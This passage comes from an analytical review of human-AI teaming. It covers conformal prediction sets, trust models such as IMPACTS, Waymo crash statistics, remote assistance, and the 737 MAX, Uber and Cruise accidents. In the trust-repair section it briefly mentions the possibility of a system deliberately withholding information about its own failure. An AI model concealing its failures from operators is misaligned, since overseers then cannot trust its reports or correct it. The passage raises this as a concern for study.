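A machine can also express uncertainty by offering several answers. The conformal methods described earlier can produce a set of answers that contains the right one in, say, 95% of cases, provided new cases resemble the calibration data. A larger set indicates more uncertainty.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested such sets with 599 people, who each labelled 16 photographs. One group had no help. The others saw the AI's best guess with a confidence score, its ten best guesses with scores, or a conformal set. Most of the photographs had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which made them unlike the AI's training data. On the easier corrupted images, people with conformal sets did worst, at 79.5%, compared with 89.6% for those who saw one guess. On the hard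 ones the order changed:

| Display | Accuracy, hard images with shorter sets (about 30 labels) | Accuracy, hard images with longer sets (about 91 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Best guess with confidence | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Ten best guesses with confidence | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

Showing people a single guess made them less accurate than giving them no help. Prediction sets were much better, but when the sets grew to about 91 labels, people did just as well without them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it might be best to show no predictions in such cases. They used the correct answers to sort the images into easy and hard. A machine in service would not have those answers, so it would have to identify these cases from the length of the set. Although the images were corrupted, the sets still contained the right answer fairly often, which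 the conformal guarantee does not ensure.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls the best use of a prediction set in decision making "underdefined". For example, if a drone reports that a landing site is either clear or occupied, an operator who wants to avoid the worst outcome will divert. But diverting is also risky, and to weigh it against landing, the operator needs to know which possibility is more likely, which the set does not show.

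Some designs avoid this problem by making the person choose from the set. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this with 1,600 people, who played a game about containing wildfires. An AI scored each possible action from 0 to 1, and the player could choose only actions that scored within a set distance, ε, of the best one, apart from a small random adjustment. The player has virtually no choice if ε is 0 and can do anything if it is 1. A search algorithm finds the value of ε that gives the best results. People with this help scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and over 2% higher than the AI alone. They did not have to judge when to trust the AI, because the limits on their choices partly determined when they relied on it.

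Under this restriction, a person cannot choose an action that the AI has wrongly ruled out. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites work on this "counterfactual harm", where someone would have done better without the restriction. For example, the drone operator who has received a new storm warning must be able to cancel a flight even if the planning software scores cancellation very low. Designers could keep emergency actions always available, but they would then need to retest the system. The wildfire experiment optimised average scores, which could improve even if a rare disaster became more likely.

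### Are people and AI better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither showing the AI's confidence nor providing explanations made a significant difference to this second result.

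The benefit of combining people with AI depended on which performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI.

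The meta-analysis undermines any safety case that assumes, without evidence, that adding a person makes a capable machine safer. But it does not show that drones should fly without operators. It included only tasks that a person and an AI could each do alone, because it needed both scores for comparison. This excludes some of the most interdependent teams, such as an operator with more drones than one person could fly by hand. Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, whereas a regulator may accept some unnecessary interruptions to prevent one crash.

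Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and argue that its result is too pessimistic. The typical experiment had one session, no practice and a median of 30 trials, and did not tell participants whether their decisions were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. Human–AI combinations scored *g* = 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, relative to the better of the human or the AI alone, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (*g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without), perhaps because people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe. But none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about them may explain the difference.

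Feedback is also hard to provide in real operations. An operator who approves a flight will find out whether it succeeded, but one who cancels it usually won't find out whether it would have failed. The company could provide some of the missing feedback by having a mechanic test the battery after each cancelled flight, or by replaying the flight in a simulator.

### Short sessions and small stakes

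Participants in these experiments had little to lose. Li and Steyvers paid one cent for each correct answer, up to 50 cents. Mangalindan and colleagues fitted their model to data from first- and second-year college students who spent about an hour with the robot. Trained operators may notice more than students do, and people responsible for a real crash may be more careful. But months of good performance may make operators less attentive, which an hour-long experiment cannot show. The laboratory results could therefore be either too optimistic or too pessimistic for a working team.

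Mistakes are also far more common in the laboratory than in service, because an experiment needs many of them to detect a difference in how people respond. Suppose the drone company wants to know whether showing uncertainty raises the rejection of bad advice from 67% to 81%, as it did for Mercado and colleagues. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, it needs about 150 wrong recommendations for each display, even if every response is independent. If wrong recommendations naturally occur on 1 in 100 flights, this would take about 15,000 flights per display. The company could instead stage the mistakes in a simulator, rarely enough that operators do not come to expect them. With one wrong recommendation per operator per week among many correct ones, ten operators would need 15 weeks for each display. Even this would probably be too short, because 150 responses from ten people provide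 less information than one response each from 150 people.

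## Expert feedback from a field exercise: the IMPACTS trust model

A 2018 military exercise in Australia produced opinions from seven trained military experts who had worked with real and simulated uncrewed vehicles. These opinions are a different kind of evidence from controlled experiments. Ming Hou, who named the three conditions, and two colleagues use them to support IMPACTS, their model of trust.

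### The seven elements

*IMPACTS* (Hou, Ho and Dunwoody, 2021) argues that earlier models explain what affects trust but give designers little practical help. It starts from trust between people, which it says depends on capability and integrity. Machines are already more capable than people at some tasks, so the paper concentrates on how a designer could build something like integrity, and proposes seven characteristics for doing so. An earlier version, *IMPACT* (Hou, 2020), listed six, with predictability and agility instead of performance and adaptivity, and did not include security.

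The last column of the table is not part of the model. It matches each element to the condition it could help with most.

| Element | What it requires | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The machine pursues the goal it shares with its human partner, within legal and ethical limits, and makes its aims clear | Incomplete information |
| Measurability | People can observe the machine's behaviour, measure its actions and analyse the patterns | Insufficient data |
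| Performance | The machine is consistent, works as intended, makes few errors and behaves as people expect | Indeterministic conditions |
| Adaptivity | The machine adjusts to changes in the person, the system or the surroundings | Indeterministic conditions |
| Communication | Information flows both ways, at the right time, in the right format and to the right person | Incomplete information |
| Transparency | The person can understand the machine's reasoning and predict what it will do | Incomplete information |
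| Security | The machine stays protected against accidents and attacks, and its makers explain how | Insufficient data, when attackers tamper with training data |

Some of these elements are remedies and others are goals. Measurability is a remedy. For example, if the delivery company's drones record every landing, the company can estimate how often landings fail. Performance is a goal that the company hopes to demonstrate with those records, but it may be unable to do so when data are scarce.

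The elements can also conflict. A drone that adapts its route to the wind may be harder to predict, and Hou and colleagues warn that unexpected actions can quickly reduce trust. They also cite an argument that too much detail about security measures may reduce trust, so a designer cannot simply maximise transparency. The model does not specify how much of one element to give up for another.

Hou and colleagues define trustworthiness as the machine's *perceived* capability or integrity. A questionnaire can measure that perception, but not how much trust the machine deserves.

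### Who sees and who approves

Hou and colleagues used the model to design a decision aid for drone crews called the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement. In earlier trials at Defence Research and Development Canada, crews had lost track of the situation while engaging a target, and their missions had failed. The procedure was long and complicated, and crews did not always know the rules of engagement or the laws of armed conflict well enough.

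The aid gives everyone involved the same display of which steps are complete and what comes next. Crew members fill in checklists, and the pilot, who usually commands the crew, confirms them and sends requests to a tasking authority outside the crew. The authority must approve first the use of force and then the release of a weapon. It can refuse either request and mark the checklist items that were missing or inadequate, so the crew can see why a step has stalled.

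The software also finds the rules that apply to the mission, updates the checklists if the mission changes, and checks the estimated harm to civilians. It blocks any proposed strike that would break a rule and suggests an alternative to the tasking authority.

This mainly remedies incomplete information. A similar shared display might have prevented the imagined accident in which a drone's operator knew about stronger winds but its planning software had no data on them. The display does little when nobody has the facts. If no sensor has detected the people inside a building, the estimate of civilian harm will leave them out, and every step on the display may still appear complete.

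Hou and colleagues describe how the aid exhibits each of the seven elements, but they count some features under several elements. The status display, for instance, counts towards performance, communication and transparency. A display can reasonably serve several purposes, but if crews like this one, nobody can tell which element is responsible.

### Autonomous Warrior 2018

The aid was field-tested in November 2018 at Jervis Bay, Australia, as part of a larger command system called AIM. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports that AIM combined 22 components from 14 organisations in five countries. It let one operator manage 17 uncrewed air, sea and land vehicles, six real and the rest simulated.

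The seven experts came from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. In six live trials, they watched an experienced operator handle scenarios involving smuggling, the protection of a military unit and an attack on a base, and commented on and rated the system. In seven simulated trials, each an hour long with 35 tasks, the experts took turns at the controls.

The system as a whole did well. Operators completed over 92% of their missions' requirements on average, took about 100 seconds to respond to intruders and answered more than 95% of their commander's questions correctly. Six of the seven experts saw great value in the concept, and all seven thought it could shorten response times. The experts' trust in the system "varied somewhat", which Pongracic and colleagues attributed to the system's immaturity, the experts' limited understanding of it, or both. One expert wrote that operators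 would need more practice to build proficiency and trust.

Each expert completed a trust questionnaire twice, once after operating the system and once at the end of the exercise. The experts gave scores from 1 to 7 for reliability, dependability, predictability, availability, resilience, safety and security. These only partly match the seven elements of IMPACTS. Security is on both lists and predictability is part of performance, but the questionnaire had no separate scores for intention, adaptivity, communication or transparency, so even perfect scores would have provided little evidence about the model.

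The questionnaire also covered AIM as a whole. Hou and colleagues explain that the exercise was too complex to score each technology separately, so their evidence about the decision aid comes from answers to other questions and debriefing comments. These were very favourable. Four of the seven experts named the aid among AIM's three greatest strengths. One called it "the most trustworthy of the whole thing", and another valued it because "it doesn't let you inadvertently engage before you have permission".

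This is good evidence that experienced users found the aid useful and easy to understand, which matters because crews tend to work around tools they dislike. It is much weaker evidence about safety. Even if no crew had engaged a target without permission in any of the 13 trials, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that such an error occurs in fewer than about 21% of similar trials. Pongracic and colleagues list the accuracy of weapon engagements among their measures but give no result for it.

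A fair test of the aid would compare crews who have it with crews who don't. Suppose crews without the aid make a serious procedural error in 10% of engagements, and the aid cuts this to 2%. Researchers would need about 140 simulated engagements with the aid and 140 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Researchers would also have to introduce occasional errors into the aid, perhaps by leaving a school out of its map, and count how often crews notice, to find out whether crews rely on it appropriately. The favourable comments are not enough to establish this, because a crew that likes the aid may check the map less carefully.

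Testing the model itself would be harder, because seven elements that can each be strong or weak give 128 possible versions of the aid. Researchers could estimate the effect of every element by testing eight well-chosen versions, but only if no element changes the effect of another. That condition is unlikely to hold. For example, an excellent explanation is of little use if it reaches the crew too late.

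Hou and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the exercise had assessed the model only indirectly and that its seven elements needed further empirical validation. This fits the evidence better than Hou's later statement, in *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis*, that the elements were "validated in a large-scale military exercise".

### Managing trust during a mission

IMPACTS guides the design of a machine, but an operator's trust also changes while the machine is in use. The later article therefore proposes a *trust management system*, which would monitor trust during a mission to keep it at the right level. Hou calls this "trust homeostasis", by analogy with how the body keeps its temperature steady.

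Before the mission, the system gives the operator a trust score based on that person's general disposition to trust. During the mission it adjusts the score for the situation and for any difference between the robot's expected and observed behaviour. It also estimates how much trust the robot deserves. For this it takes the operator's perception of the robot's trustworthiness and corrects it using the robot's assessment of itself. In simplified form, it then calculates

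gap = operator's trust − robot's estimated trustworthiness

A large positive gap means that the operator trusts the robot too much, and a large negative gap means that the operator trusts it too little. If the gap passes a threshold in either direction, the system requests a *trust repair*. Another component uses information about the operator and the situation to infer what went wrong and choose a response.

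In Hou's example, a robot arrives late because it lost its GPS signal and had to navigate with internal sensors, which is slower. The interface might display an apology, explain the delay, offer earlier warnings in future and suggest that the operator steer the robot until GPS returns.

These responses would affect safety differently. The explanation tells the operator when to expect another delay, and manual control reduces the team's dependence on the weakened navigation. An apology does neither, so any trust it restores is unrelated to how the robot will perform on its next trip. Hou rejects blame and denial as unethical ways to repair trust. IEEE Systems, Man and Cybernetics Magazine (2022) raises the more troubling possibility that a system might deliberately withhold information about its own failure, and calls for more work on which repairs are acceptable.

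Explanations can help restore trust, though perhaps not immediately. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a computer-based experiment in which a robot declined a request for help. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but recovered better over time when it gave an explanation. A trust management system would have to allow for this delay, or it might treat a slow recovery as a failed repair and send the operator repeated messages.

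### Estimating how much trust a machine deserves

The system needs two estimates, and both are difficult to make. According to *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), estimating a supervisor's trust requires a model of how trust changes, and fitting that model requires measurements of trust during the work. Questionnaires interrupt the operator, and research cited in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) shows that people interpret the questions differently. Eye tracking can replace questionnaires, but only if the operator wears or sits near suitable sensors.

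Estimating the robot's trustworthiness is even harder because all three of Hou's conditions apply. Suppose the system scores trust and trustworthiness from 0 to 1, treats trustworthiness as the chance that the robot will arrive on time, and requests a repair when the two differ by more than 0.1. The robot has made 20 trips without GPS and been late on two of them. Its estimated trustworthiness is 0.9, but with so few trips the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.99. If the operator's trust is 0.8, it may be as much as 0.19 too low or 0.12 too high, so the system has too little data to determine whether to raise or lower it.

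Incomplete information can make the system do harm. A robot can easily detect that it has lost its GPS signal, but it may not detect that the signal is wrong. It would then go to the wrong place while still rating itself highly. If an operator noticed the error and sensibly lost trust in the robot, the system would classify the operator's trust as too low and try to restore it.

Indeterministic conditions make individual events hard to interpret. If a robot is normally late on about one trip in ten, a single late arrival is a poor reason to change anyone's trust in it. The system usually needs many trips to distinguish bad luck from a real decline, but the operator may need help on the next one.

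The design itself is also flawed because it uses the operator's opinion on both sides of the comparison between trust and trustworthiness, which can hide part of the operator's error. Suppose the operator's trust and perception of the robot are both 0.9, while the robot correctly rates itself at 0.6. If the system averaged the perception and the self-rating, it would put the robot's trustworthiness at 0.75. The gap would appear to be 0.15 instead of 0.3, so a system with a threshold of 0.2 would do nothing. An estimate of trustworthiness based on test results and independent sensors would avoid this problem.

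### Trust in an autonomous aircraft

In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) applied the homeostasis idea to a real aircraft, but did not test the management system. The study covered about 200 hours of tests on a small two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, fly and land by itself. Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed videos and flight data from 2021 to 2023. They estimated how much they had trusted the aircraft at each moment, and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control. In this version of the model, a person intervenes when the trust needed exceeds the trust felt.

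The trust needed was low while the aircraft taxied, rose during take-off and was highest during landing. A pilot's hand would hover over the disengage switch during the risky phases and move away from it in level flight. Pilots sometimes took over during taxiing because the software drove too gently and they became impatient, rather than for safety reasons. They also preferred to fly violent test manoeuvres themselves, although they knew the software had finer control.

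These observations suggest that a single trust score for the whole mission would be too crude. The delivery company's operator might reasonably leave a drone alone while it cruises and watch it closely as it lands, without changing their opinion of it. The impatient pilots are also a reason not to treat every intervention as a sign of distrust.

But the study cannot confirm that people intervene when their trust falls below the level they need. The participants estimated their past trust partly from when they had disengaged the autopilot, so their estimates were bound to agree with their interventions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody recorded trust at the time and that models of this kind cannot yet make detailed numerical predictions.

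### Lowering the trust a task requires

Webb and Hunt propose a broader approach that aims to keep trust "good enough" for the task at hand. If trust is too low, the team can try to raise it or change the task so that less trust is needed, usually by giving a person more control. Webb and Hunt also propose that the team agree before a mission on when control should change hands. For example, a robot that must choose between watching a building and helping a civilian to leave should refer the decision to a person.

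This is an attractive option when data are scarce, because the team can respond to doubt about the robot without first working out exactly how trustworthy it is. The delivery company might have an operator steer a drone whenever it lands in unfamiliar conditions. But the operator needs the skill to steer it, and cannot steer several drones at once. Webb and Hunt's proposal is an outline for further research and needs testing as much as Hou's system does.

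Hou and colleagues respond to doubts about their evidence by saying that more direct tests are planned. In 2021 they called for trials of the model with people working alongside machines. The 2022 magazine article described work on measuring trust in real time, to be followed by a series of military exercises with soldiers and robots. Hou later proposed testing a prototype of the management system in simulations and repair strategies in the field. Wang and colleagues want controlled experiments using repeatable flight manoeuvres.

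Such trials could supply much of what the 2018 exercise lacked if they measure whether operators intervene when the machine is about to fail and leave it alone when it isn't. The magazine article also suggests issuing a "trust certificate" to systems that pass. A regulator should ask whether the certificate reflects the operators' trust or the machine's trustworthiness.

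## Operating records and accident investigations

Driverless taxis have produced far more data than any laboratory trial or military exercise. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million km) in several American cities with no human driver in the car. The cars can send requests for advice to people in remote centres, so this is the record of a human-autonomy team, though the people are rarely visible.

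### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same counties, using police records and official mileage. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Police receive no report of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury. It does not adjust the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

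| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The crash counts are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals treat the human crash rate as exact, which makes little difference because that rate is based on billions of miles of driving.

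*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo, found similar results over a shorter record of 56.7 million miles. Collisions with other vehicles at intersections accounted for the largest share of the improvement. Waymo had 96% fewer such collisions involving injuries than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%).

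An independent study matters more here because Waymo has an obvious interest in the answer. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body in the United States. Crash reports from driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because, until 2025, American rules required operators of driverless cars to report almost any contact, while human drivers often do not report even serious dents. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company's name on the door. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

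These judgements are subjective, but the researchers checked them against mentions of police involvement in the federal reports. The reports mentioned it in 68% of the crashes the researchers had judged reportable and in 16% of the others.

Waymo's cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. They also seemed to be hit from behind less often, but chance could explain that difference.

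The results are less certain for particular cities and types of crash. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than human drivers', but that rate was based on two crashes in about half a million miles. The IIHS study found no improvement for crashes involving cyclists, but it included only three. With more than five times the mileage, Waymo now reports nine injury crashes involving cyclists where human drivers would have had 65.

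Some of Waymo's advantage comes from having fewer people to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. In the IIHS sample, 15 of the 33 crashes with people in the Waymo involved a known or possible injury, compared with 6 of the 31 with the car empty. If all 64 cars had carried people and the same share of crashes had involved injury as in the occupied cars, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. A proportional increase would raise the injury ratio from 0.19 to only 0.26. Waymo adds that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injuries.

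The human average is also an easy benchmark in some respects, because it includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating this average does not make a driverless car "safe". The record also cannot support claims about conditions it does not include. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, and neither study's main comparison covers freeways. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which seems fair.

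### Deaths and software updates

Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths. Its 271 million miles are almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for showing that driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers, but their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo does not list separately how many of its three most serious crashes were fatal.

In local data, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. As a rough estimate, human drivers at that rate would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If Waymo were no safer than human drivers, it would have only a 1.7% chance of one or none, so a count that low would be good evidence that it is safer. A count of two would be less convincing, because the chance of two or fewer is about 6%.

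Even a much safer fleet might not pass this test yet. If Waymo's true fatal crash rate were 80% lower than the human rate, it could expect 1.2 fatal crashes and would still have about a one in three chance of two or more. Waymo says it tests an outcome only after calculating that the record is long enough to detect a difference. This policy is sensible because a company free to choose when to publish could do so when the count happened to be low. The absence of deaths in the IIHS study provides hardly any information, because human drivers would also have had about a one in three chance of no deaths over 50 million miles.

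Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software. About four-fifths of the miles date from 2025 or later, so old versions do not dominate, but a single bad update could still go unnoticed. If an update doubled the rate of every kind of crash, then over 10 million miles, which the cars drive in less than a month at the recent average, crashes with injuries would rise from about 7 to 13, and the company would probably notice. The expected number of serious crashes would rise from 0.1 to 0.2, so most likely none would happen. The company could use minor crashes as an early warning, but only for faults that make both minor and serious crashes more common. An update that made the car worse at detecting people lying in the road, for example, might add very few minor crashes.

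Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and uses this crash record only afterwards, to check the process.

### Remote assistance

When a driverless taxi cannot interpret a situation, such as a confusing road closure, it can send images to a remote worker for guidance. The worker usually gives information or approves a plan, while the car continues to control its own steering and brakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on replies from seven companies, found that Tesla was the one clear exception, because its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour.

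According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) places them in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a US team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle. Half of Waymo's remote workers are abroad and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office criticises this because traffic rules differ between countries.

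None of the seven companies would tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often its cars ask for help. In the letter that opened the inquiry, he had noted that companies disclosed little about this except where a few state laws required it (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

The number of staff does not show how often agents receive requests either. Between the end of 2024 and June 2026, Waymo's fleet drove an average of about 17,000 miles an hour, or roughly 240 miles for each of 70 agents. If every request took one minute and the agents never rested, they could answer one request every four miles. The true rate could be anywhere below that.

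How often the cars need help matters because Waymo's crash rates describe its cars with their present support, however often they use it. If the company doubled the number of cars per agent, the old record would not show how much the risk would change. It might change very little if cars need help once in 10,000 miles, but if they need it every ten miles, queues might form and tired agents might start approving plans without looking.

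Federal crash data do not fill this gap. Teoh and colleagues found that the database puts remote driving and remote assistance in the same category. It listed all of Waymo's driverless crashes as having no operator, even though Waymo uses remote assistance, but listed similar crashes of its former competitor Cruise under remote operation. Comparing the "no operator" and "remote operation" categories would therefore compare the two companies rather than different ways of using people.

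The senator's report raises more concern about delay. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and Waymo's were 150 for American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 30 miles an hour, a car with a delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction travels about 7 metres while the images and the answer are in transit. If the agent needs five seconds to understand the scene, the car travels another 67 metres. The agent's thinking time is therefore the larger problem when the car is moving, though neither delay matters much once it has stopped. Several companies said their cars would pull over if the connection became too slow, which is reasonable if the car can do so without help.

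### Accidents that people prevent

Crash records leave out the accidents that somebody prevented. The best figures on these come from a review of averted aviation catastrophes that Neogi and colleagues cite. Equipment malfunctioned in 55% of the incidents, and over 45% of those malfunctions had no procedure. Pilots therefore had to deal with broken equipment without written instructions in about a quarter of the incidents.

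This is good evidence that people supply something designers left out. It can't be used to estimate how reliably they do so, because the review included only incidents that ended well. If it included 55 malfunctions and pilots had failed to save the aircraft in 5 others, their success rate would be 92%. If they had failed in another 55, it would be 50%. A safety case needs the probability that a crew succeeds after a malfunction, but the review gives only the share of successful outcomes that involved one.

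These pilots were also sitting in the aircraft, where they could feel a vibration or smell smoke, which the operator of a delivery drone can't do. Neogi and colleagues conclude that new kinds of aircraft will still rely on people to handle unforeseen events, but that designers have little research to help them predict how a new division of work will affect people's ability to do so. Automating the easy parts of a job may remove the practice that made operators good at the hard parts.

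### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 28 October 2018 the crew of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX prevented an accident of this kind. Shortly after take-off from Bali, a newly fitted sensor on one side of the aircraft showed the nose about 21 degrees too high. Warnings went off, and the aircraft began to push its own nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped the crew work out what was happening. They cut electric power to the *stabiliser*, the movable surface on the tail that was forcing the nose down, and flew on to Jakarta.

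The system responsible was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It moved the stabiliser when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It used only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew did not know it existed. Afterwards they reported some of the false readings, but not the stall warning or their use of the cut-out switches. Mechanics did not find the faulty sensor.

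The next morning another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and each time the captain used a switch on the control column to bring it back up. He then handed control to the first officer, who corrected the stabiliser less, and the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died.

Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and counter it with the usual procedure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that simulator tests had not exposed the mistake because Boeing had simulated the stabiliser's movement but not the false sensor reading that would cause it. The pilots in the tests therefore did not have to cope with a shaking control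 column and conflicting speed and altitude readings at the same time.

The fault created the danger and also made the crew less able to deal with it. The same dependence arises when one faulty sensor misleads both a drone and its operator. There had been at least one warning. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

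After the Lion Air crash, the authorities reminded pilots to cut the power to the stabiliser, and Boeing told airlines about MCAS. This supplied much of the missing information but did not prevent a second accident. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX just after take-off. The crew cut the power as instructed, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the manual wheel too hard to turn. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. The remedy relied on crews having the time and strength to complete the procedure, as well as knowing it.

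Neogi and colleagues suggest simulations with real pilots when past experience doesn't indicate how a crew will respond. The Lion Air accident shows that such a simulation should start from the broken part and reproduce everything the crew would see, hear and feel as a result.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

A supervisor can have too little to do, unlike the 737 MAX pilots, who had too much to deal with. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with one employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

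The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classified it as a vehicle, then switched between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier movements when predicting its path, so it failed to recognise that something was steadily crossing the road. The software's designers had also made no provision for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

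The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second before responding. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently, and it relied on the employee to act in the meantime. But the car did not sound an alert until the delay was over, 0.2 seconds before impact. The employee had been looking down towards a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

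The delay made a large difference. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the software recognised the danger would have cut the impact speed to below 20 miles an hour, ignoring any lag in the brakes. An alert five seconds earlier might have been better still. The car had relevant information during those seconds but gave none of it to the person responsible for supervising it.

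The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment and supervision. Months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test software was driving. Safety therefore depended on one person paying constant attention to a car that nearly always drove correctly. Engineers could have predicted from decades of research on passive monitoring that even a conscientious employee's attention would eventually lapse.

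### A fallback and a wrong answer

A car with nobody behind the wheel avoids this weakness but needs another safeguard for when its software gets a situation wrong. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

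Pulling over is the standard minimal risk manoeuvre, and it would probably have been right after a minor collision with another car. The safety argument depended on the taxi correctly identifying what kind of collision it had been in. A driver in the car would very likely have realised that a person was underneath and stayed still. Remote staff could have made that judgement only if the taxi had waited for them before moving. A rule to wait after every collision would sometimes leave cars blocking busy roads, but here it would have prevented the second injury.

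Regulators also lacked information, because Cruise's first reports did not make clear that its car had dragged the woman. In 2024 the company, which had already stopped its driverless service, settled with the federal road safety agency for failing to report the crash fully. Cruise had not published its mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could count its crashes but not calculate a crash rate.

A more recent case is the subject of an NTSB investigation, on which the board published in March 2026. According to Markey's office, a Waymo requested help from a remote agent, relied on the incorrect information it received and illegally passed a school bus displaying its stop sign. The office asks whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. It also asks why the car followed the advice, since all seven companies had said their software would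 ignore a dangerous suggestion.

That last assurance is weaker than it sounds, because a car asks for help when it is unsure, and an unsure car is badly placed to check the answer. Suppose it puts the chance that a bus is displaying its stop sign at 70%, and remote agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. If the agent replies that there is no sign, the car should lower its estimate to

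(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 4.5%

A car that followed the more likely view would drive on. It would be wrong in about one in 22 such cases, and children might be crossing. The software could wait unless the chance of being wrong was below, say, 0.1%, but it would then have to overrule almost every agent who told it to pass a bus. Asking a second agent would help if the two made independent mistakes, but much less if the sign was hard to see in the picture they both received.

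### Hindsight and missing comparisons

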